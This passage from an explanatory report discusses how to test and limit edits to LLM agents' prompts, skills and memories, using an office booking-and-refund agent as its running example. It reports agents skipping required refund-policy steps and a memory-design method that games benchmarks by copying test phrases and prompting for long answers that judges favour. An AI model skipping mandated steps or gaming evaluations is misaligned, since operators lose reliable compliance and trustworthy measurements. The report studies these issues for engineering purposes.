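The results on held-out questions are weaker evidence for the method. Over five runs each, unmodified MemPro gained an average of 3.2 points, and MemPro with all the additions gained 4.8. A control that added only a second test of each version, and averaged the two scores, gained 2.6. The 95% intervals for the full version's advantage over each of the other two include zero, and an earlier comparison with fewer runs showed no advantage. The additions did seem to make the results more consistent from run to run. Because Fang and colleagues tested the additions together, it isn't clear how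 much the acceptance rule contributed.

#### A gate on newly broken tasks

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats improving an agent like releasing software. Each round, the system produces one candidate version with a note on the kind of failure it should fix. It then lists the tasks the candidate newly passes and those it newly fails. It treats new failures as the main risk, but also checks whether most of the repairs are of the intended kind.

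On a tool-use benchmark, AgentDevel accepted the first candidate, which repaired 38 tasks and broke 4. It rejected the third, which repaired 42 and broke 28, although a rule based on the overall score would have accepted it for its net gain of 14 tasks.

On a benchmark of simulated websites, the accepted versions broke a total of 18 development tasks with this gate and 95 without it. The final success rate on separate test tasks was 34.2% with the gate and 35.0% without, so the gate prevented most of the regressions while lowering the success rate little or not at all.

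AgentDevel doesn't repeat runs to separate real regressions from chance failures. With an agent as variable as the office's, where 6 of 14 regressions were due to chance, a strict gate would reject many harmless edits. Zhang also leaves the developer to decide how many regressions are acceptable.

#### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test produces too many false alarms if you check the results after every few tasks and stop as soon as the edit looks good, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like an improvement. ZayxShawn proposes a rule, also called PACE, that avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

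PACE starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on each task whose outcome changes. A repair multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a regression multiplies it by 0.5. PACE accepts the edit as soon as the stake reaches 20, so eight repairs in a row from the start are enough. If the edit doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks it.

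In the experiment with no large improvement available, PACE accepted less than one edit per run on average. In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt. PACE accepted only its removal in all five runs, while the any-rise rule accepted three or more edits per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE here, so the advantage of betting is clearer in theory than in this result. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE recovered 14 of the 18 points available. The any-rise rule recovered all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits.

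PACE can reject real improvements. With bets of half the stake, the stake tends to shrink unless an edit makes at least 1.7 repairs for every regression. An edit that repairs three tasks for every two it breaks will usually fail, even when tested on thousands of tasks. Smaller bets would solve this, but obvious improvements would then need more tasks to pass. The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so a loop that tries 100 useless edits may accept up to five on average.

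The table applies the rules to four results, assuming that all the changes are stable.

| Repairs and regressions | Any rise | Paired acceptance | AgentDevel | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 and 4 | Accept | Accept (z = 5.2) | Accepted | Accept |
| 12 and 4 | Accept | Accept (z = 2.0) | No fixed threshold | Reject in five of six orders |
| 42 and 28 | Accept | Accept (z = 1.7) | Rejected | Reject in most orders |
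| 20 and 14 | Accept | Accept (z = 1.0) | No fixed threshold | Reject in most orders |

PACE's decision on 12 repairs and 4 regressions depends on the order of the tasks. If most of the repairs come first, the stake reaches 20 and the test stops. Otherwise, the stake ends at about 8.

A rule that only counts tasks gives a fraudulent refund the same weight as a late booking. The office company would do better to keep a short list of failures that rule out an edit, whatever else it fixes. Fu and colleagues still list self-editing without regressions as an open problem.

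### How repeated selection wears out a test set

A test set becomes less informative each time someone uses it to choose between edits, partly because some edits score well by luck. Suppose the company tries 20 useless edits on its 200 tasks and compares each with a fresh run of the old version. On average, each edit will show six chance repairs and six chance regressions, but the difference between the two will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 tasks. The best of the 20 will seem to gain six or seven tasks, about as many as the refund line did.

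Retesting the version that the loop selected for its high score exposes this kind of error. Fang and colleagues did this in five of their runs, and the scores fell by 3 to 6 points. The selected versions still scored at least 4.5 points higher than the starting version, so part of the improvement was real.

The other reason is that edits come to fit the particular tasks in the set, which a second test on the same tasks can't reveal. In one run with repair rounds, Fang and colleagues tested each accepted version on the development questions, which the loop used to choose edits, and on the held-out questions. Between the second and eighth accepted edits, accuracy on the development questions rose from 84.1% to 92.8%. Those six additional edits brought no measurable benefit on the held-out questions, where the gain was 3.8 points after the second edit and 3.4 after the eighth.

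The gap between development and test results can be much wider. In Zhang's test on simulated websites, the final agent passed 78.5% of the development tasks but 34.2% of the test tasks. The two sets may have differed in difficulty or scoring, but checking edits for broken tasks didn't ensure that success carried over to new tasks.

A larger test set can be reused more times before its results become unreliable. When Fang and colleagues doubled the development set to 308 questions and tested each version repeatedly, unmodified MemPro gained nearly 6 points on held-out questions. Even then, only 2 of its 15 edits had an effect larger than ordinary variation.

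The most reliable protection is a set of held-out tasks that the company uses only for a final check, as Zhang did. Once a manager rewrites an edit because of a held-out result, those tasks become development tasks and need replacing. An office agent receives new requests every day, so new tasks are easy to find, but someone has to work out the correct outcome of each.

### Choosing which tasks to rerun

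A company with thousands of test tasks may not be able to run them all after every edit, but it can start with the tasks whose results are most likely to have changed. DocsChisel, for instance, collects the queries that its latest rewrite of a tool description broke. CASPER, a system by Muse and colleagues, runs only a few tasks from each group and tries to find which groups the edit affected. They tested it on an agent that fixes bugs in 500 programming tasks.

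1. The software runs the old version on every task and calculates ten measures from the records, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edits the same file.
2. A search algorithm divides the tasks into groups of about 5 to 19, so that the agent behaved similarly within each group and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed.
3. The software runs the new version on one to four tasks from each group.
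4. A classifier, trained on the effects of other changes, predicts whether each group got worse, got better or stayed the same. It uses the change in the failure rate and the share of the group that the software reran.
5. The software puts the groups that probably got worse at the top of the list, starting with those where the agent's behavior changed most.

Muse and colleagues tried this on two model changes and two prompt changes. They gave an ordering of the task groups a higher score the earlier it placed the groups that had actually got worse. CASPER's orderings scored 8% to 49% higher than a random order. With one task rerun per group, or 10% to 12% of all tasks, they scored 8% to 34% higher. With four per group, they scored 37% to 46% higher, but almost half the tasks had to be rerun before ranking began. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the highest-scoring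 of 12 variants for each change.

One prompt change raised the agent's success rate from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet 12 of the 60 groups got worse. Some of these may have got worse only by chance, because the search had formed groups whose tasks nearly all had the same outcome in a single run. If all five tasks in a group succeeded in that run, the group can't improve, and one unlucky failure in the next run makes it count as worse.

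CASPER also needs adapting to each kind of work. One of its measures compares the files the agent edited with those in the correct solution, and a booking has no equivalent. The office company could use a simpler version by grouping its tasks by hand, rerunning a few from each group after an edit, and then running the rest of any group with a new failure.

### Anthropic's release controls

In April 2026, Anthropic announced new controls on changes to Claude Code's system prompt, after an instruction limiting the length of its output made it worse at programming. Every change must now go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and the company continues to remove lines one at a time to measure their effects. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. Changes that might make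 the model less capable also get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

The broader evaluations would probably have caught the length limit, because one of them later did. Running them on each model also helps rule out chance, since the score on that evaluation fell for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

Removing lines one at a time shows which line caused a drop in an evaluation score, so it would have caught the problem only with an evaluation that measured the affected behavior. Limiting the instruction to Opus 4.7 would have protected users of the two older models, but it would not have detected the problem.

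A waiting period and a gradual release would have been less certain to help. Weeks of internal testing hadn't exposed the problem. In a gradual release, different users give the two versions different tasks, so the comparison isn't paired, and detecting a drop from 70% to 67% takes thousands of tasks per version. Claude Code handles far more tasks than that, but most have no automatic check that the result is right. Anthropic would have had to rely largely on complaints, which it had found hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. A gradual release would still have reduced the number of people affected in the four days before Anthropic removed the line.

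### The cost of testing and the cost of a missed regression

Testing the refund line on 200 tasks, with two versions and three runs each, takes 1,200 runs. At 20 cents a run, that costs $240. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 tasks a week, and a bad edit makes 3% of them fail. If each failure costs $10 to fix, the company loses $600 a week, or $2,400 if it takes four weeks to notice. If one edit in five is this bad and the test catches half of them, testing saves an average of $240 per edit, which equals the cost of the test.

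With these figures, the company could reasonably test some edits and skip others. Testing is more worthwhile for a larger business, because the cost of a test stays the same while the harm from a bad edit grows with the number of tasks. With ten times as many customers, the same test would save ten times what it costs. Testing is also more worthwhile when an edit could cause a failure that the company can't fix for $10, such as a large refund to a fraudster, provided that the test includes such a case.

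It is safer to choose which edits to test by what the agent could do wrong than by how long the edits are. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends this for fields such as healthcare, with separate tests for each kind of risk. An edit to a prompt or to the documents a model consults can change a product's behavior without changing its code. If the change is significant, a company in such a field may have to reassess the product or even notify the regulator.

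The office company could also save money by testing a week's edits together and testing them separately only if something breaks. This takes one full test instead of five or six. However, if one edit fixes a task and another breaks one, the total score may not show the regression, so the manager would still have to read the list of broken tasks.

Automatic loops run tests in every round, and careful rules can add to the computation. Over ten rounds, the coding model in Fang and colleagues' experiment used 132 million tokens with unmodified MemPro and 265 to 375 million with repair rounds. Other rules reduce the amount of testing. When there was one large improvement to find, PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than the rule that accepts any rise in score, because it stopped as soon as the evidence was clear.

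## Limiting which tasks an edit can reach

The office company can also prevent side effects by limiting an edit to the tasks it was written for. The manager could reword the refund line, build the rule into the refund tool, load the line only for refunds, add it for only one model, or keep separate memories for separate jobs.

Some of these limits are only written instructions, so they work only if the model interprets them correctly. A program enforces the others, either by choosing which text enters the context or by checking what the agent tries to do. *LLM context is composed without scoping*, a working note on agent design, explains the difference by comparing a context with computer code. A programmer can define a name inside one function without affecting the rest of the program, but a context has no such boundaries because the model reads all of it together. Headings and tags that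 mark where an instruction applies are only conventions, so a real boundary has to come from the program that assembles the context.

### Writing the condition into the instruction

The easiest fix is to state when the instruction applies: "Before you pay a refund, confirm the order and the amount with the customer." This wording doesn't require the agent to stop before it sends an invitation or the Monday report. The repair rounds that Fang and colleagues added to MemPro narrow edits similarly, but automatically. The agent still reads the refund instruction in every job and may apply it to something similar, such as account credit. It may also pay a refund without confirming.

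Agents often skip steps that are only written instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a company whose agent must open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit before it pays a refund. Three versions of the agent with the same written policy skipped the credit offer in 10, 16 and 10 of their 30 trials each, or 36 of 90 in total. In a broader set of tasks, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of cases, for example by missing a condition.

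Saying which rule comes first may not help either. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a file of rules and tested each rule with a separate task. The agents followed most of the rules in nearly every run. But one task depended on which rule the file gave the highest priority, and the agents failed it in all 24 runs in which the file was loaded.

### Checking the rule in the refund tool

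The company could program the refund tool to reject a payment until the customer has agreed to a message that names the order and the amount. The agent can't skip this check, and the change doesn't affect bookings or reports because they never call the tool. In the enforced version of the refund policy above, a program likewise blocks the payment until the ticket, the extension and the credit are on record.

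A rejected call can also help the agent correct itself. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent tries to refund an order to a customer's credit card, although the customer paid with a gift card. A program checks the request against the payment history and rejects it. The agent explains the rule, the customer agrees to a refund to the gift card, and the second attempt succeeds. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that enforcing airline and retail rules outside the model improved compliance while preserving task success.

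But a faulty check blocks correct actions just as reliably. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model turned an airline's written policy into code, which flagged 11.3% of correct database changes as violations. The rate fell to 1.4% after the model revised the code once, using examples of flagged calls. Code also can't judge everything that matters. It can check that the customer answered "yes", but may not detect that the "yes" was to a different question. The check also applies to every program that calls the refund tool, including one that issues bulk refunds for a canceled event and has no customer to ask.

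### Loading text only for tasks that need it

Guidance that is too long or too vague to turn into code can stay out of the context until a task needs it. When Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models in July 2026, it moved the detailed instructions for verification and code review into separate skills, because they were crucial for some tasks but unnecessary for many others. Claude Code also loads the full definitions of some tools only when the agent searches for them. Anthropic recommends that users organize their own instructions as a tree of files instead of collecting every known practice in one place.

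If the office company puts its refund procedure in a skill, only the skill's name and description are loaded into the context for every task. But if a customer asks about a refund and then books an appointment in the same conversation, the whole procedure stays in the context during the booking.

This limit is only partly enforced, because the program withholds the text but the model decides when to load it. The program can make more of that decision itself. *Designer-RSI* (2026) describes a graphic design agent that works in three applications. Its program offers only the tools for the application in use, while the model chooses skills from a list that covers all three. The office's program could similarly leave out the refund skill for the Monday morning report, because a timer starts the report and the program therefore knows which task is running. Customers' messages are harder to sort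 because one message can include two tasks. For example, "Cancel Thursday and give me my money back" is both a booking task and a refund.

When the program wrongly leaves text out, the agent doesn't see it. Zhang and colleagues renamed the rule file in a Claude Code project from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, which Claude Code didn't load. The agent had followed three of the rules in all 12 runs before the change, and it followed none of the three in the 12 runs afterward.

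Loading text on demand also requires an extra step to fetch it. In *Skill Blocks*, Nakasuji (2026) found that on-demand loading cut the cost-adjusted input by 62.5% in a simulated science lab, where an episode typically needed one of 16 procedures. But with a short skill for answering questions, strongly encouraging the agent to load sections raised the input by 48.4%. The office's refund rule is one sentence, hardly longer than the description of the skill that would contain it, so moving it into its own skill would save almost nothing.

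### Limiting an edit to one model or one memory

Developers can limit an instruction to the model whose habits it corrects. After the length limit made Claude Code worse at programming, Anthropic added guidance on restricting instructions this way to its own CLAUDE.md. The program doesn't enforce that guidance, but it does enforce the restriction once a developer has written it into the code.

If the office runs two models and only one of them pays refunds without checking, the program can add the refund line for that model alone. The other model's tasks are then safe from side effects, but the first model still gets the line for every booking and report it handles. When the company replaces the first model, its successor starts without the line, even if it needs one.

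Giving each user a separate memory prevents one person's conventions from changing another's answers, a problem that occurred with the hospital records Yang and colleagues studied. Giving each job its own memory would keep the notes on Mr Lind's refund dispute from displacing the note that he prefers mornings. But if all the memories share the same search settings, an edit to those settings still affects every job.

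Memorix, built by Zhang and colleagues, is a compromise between shared and separate memories. It keeps general guidance and project-specific files as separate selections, and each project combines the ones it needs. When someone edits a file, existing selections keep the old version until a user accepts the new one. This stops an edit from spreading before anyone has looked at it, but a project will keep using outdated text if its users ignore the update notice.

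### Text that never arrives

The main argument against these limits is that a task may not get text it needs. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test on features of Next.js, the company's web framework, that were too new to be in the models' training data.

| Documentation available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill | 53% |
| A skill and an instruction to use it | 79% |
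| An index in the always-loaded AGENTS.md | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. The pass rates are consistent with a set of only 19 tasks, but a rise from 10 passes to 19 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The index listed only where to find each documentation page, so the agent still fetched the pages when it needed them.

The instruction to use the skill raised the share of cases in which the agent opened it to over 95%, but its wording had side effects. When told that it "MUST" invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and, in one task, missed a required change to a settings file. It made the change when told to explore the project first. A line that points to a skill is in the context for every task, so it has its own blast radius.

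Whether an agent opens a skill depends heavily on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none, with the same skills and surrounding software. An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a task needs several. In *Skill Roulette* (2026), Lee, Lulla and colleagues calculate that an agent with an independent 60% chance of loading each of four skills will load all four only 13% of the time. They plan 20,400 trials to measure how often agents load relevant skills, and whether merely having a skill available leads agents to take actions that nobody requested.

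Loading everything can be even less reliable when there is a lot to load. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on finding the right skill in a library. With 50 skills, Qwen3-14B succeeded 72% of the time when it loaded them on demand, and 13% when all of them were in its context. But with 20 skills, the smaller Qwen3-8B did better with everything loaded, succeeding 68% of the time compared with 38% on demand.

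Memory searches also miss relevant records. The *Memorix* study tested three memory systems on 19 records of earlier programming work, which were relevant to 48 later tasks. MemOS delivered 79% of the records to every related task on the first search, while the other two systems delivered 63% and 58%. Depending on the system, 8% to 27% of the tasks needed at least one more search, and some never received the record.

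Memorix avoids these repeated searches by choosing once what all the tasks in a project should read. An agent using Memorix solved 64.6% of 99 programming tasks, compared with 59.6% using MemOS and 44.4% without memory. The five-task lead over MemOS could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that choosing in advance works when a project's reading list stays fairly steady, but works less well for open-ended searches across many projects.

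### Corrections that miss a copy

When several jobs have their own copies of a text, a correction can miss one. If three jobs each have a copy of an office's opening hours, and whoever updates the hours misses any given copy 5% of the time, about one update in seven leaves at least one copy wrong.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents needed newer versions of shared files. Two or four coding agents worked on the same task at once, posted findings and files to a shared log, and copied what they needed from each other. Across 720 agent runs, the agents copied shared files 5,237 times. In 80.3% of the runs, an agent later copied a revised version of a file it had already used. If the agents had copied files only once and then worked separately, most would have been left with at least one outdated file.

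Not every revision corrected a mistake. Files that agents are still writing also change much faster than an office's standing instructions, so a smaller share of an office's copies would be outdated, but those copies could stay outdated for months.

Sharing spreads mistakes as well as corrections. On ten command-line tasks, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with four agents than with two. Mao and colleagues attribute this to each agent building less of its own solution, which lets one faulty file spread to several solutions. With so few tasks, the drop may be due to chance. When the shared log was removed and two agents could only send each other messages, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with GPT-6 Astra, and the agents were hardly faster than one working alone.

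### One memory or one for each kind of task

In *M★*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that every kind of task should have its own memory design. In their method, a coding model spends 20 rounds rewriting the program that stores and retrieves an agent's notes. They ran it separately for questions about long conversations, tasks in a simulated home, health questions, and legal and financial questions. On seven of eight measures, the resulting programs beat all the other memory methods tested.

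When the researchers moved these programs to another kind of task, the transferred program did worse than the one designed for that task in all six cases, and worse than a simple general-purpose baseline in five. A company that wants one memory for everything should therefore start with a general design rather than one tuned to its most common task.

Some of this specialization may be useful only on the benchmarks. The method kept proposing code with phrases copied from the test material, and some programs prompted the agent to write long answers, which the judging models tend to score higher. Designing one memory cost up to $90 on some benchmarks and took up to 100 hours on another.

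The results are about how a memory stores and finds notes, and they don't imply that each job needs its own copy of every fact. For example, the office could keep one record of its opening hours and let the booking and refund jobs search it in different ways.

### When sharing is worth the risk

Sharing is worth the risk when a text is true or useful in nearly every job and a task would go worse without it. The early closing time on Fridays, for example, matters to all three jobs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes loading a whole set of rules into the system prompt because they applied to every programming task, which left the agent nothing to select.

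For the refund rule, the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the agent pays 100 refunds a week and opens the refund skill for 95 of them. If one in 50 of the other five is wrong and costs $100, the company loses an average of $10 a week. Suppose also that an always-loaded line, even after rewording, spoils 1% of 1,000 weekly bookings. At $5 each, the company loses $50 a week. The skill is the better choice unless a wrong refund costs more than $500 on average. If a fraudulent refund could cost thousands, the company should put the check in the refund tool, where it doesn't depend on the model loading a skill and doesn't affect bookings.
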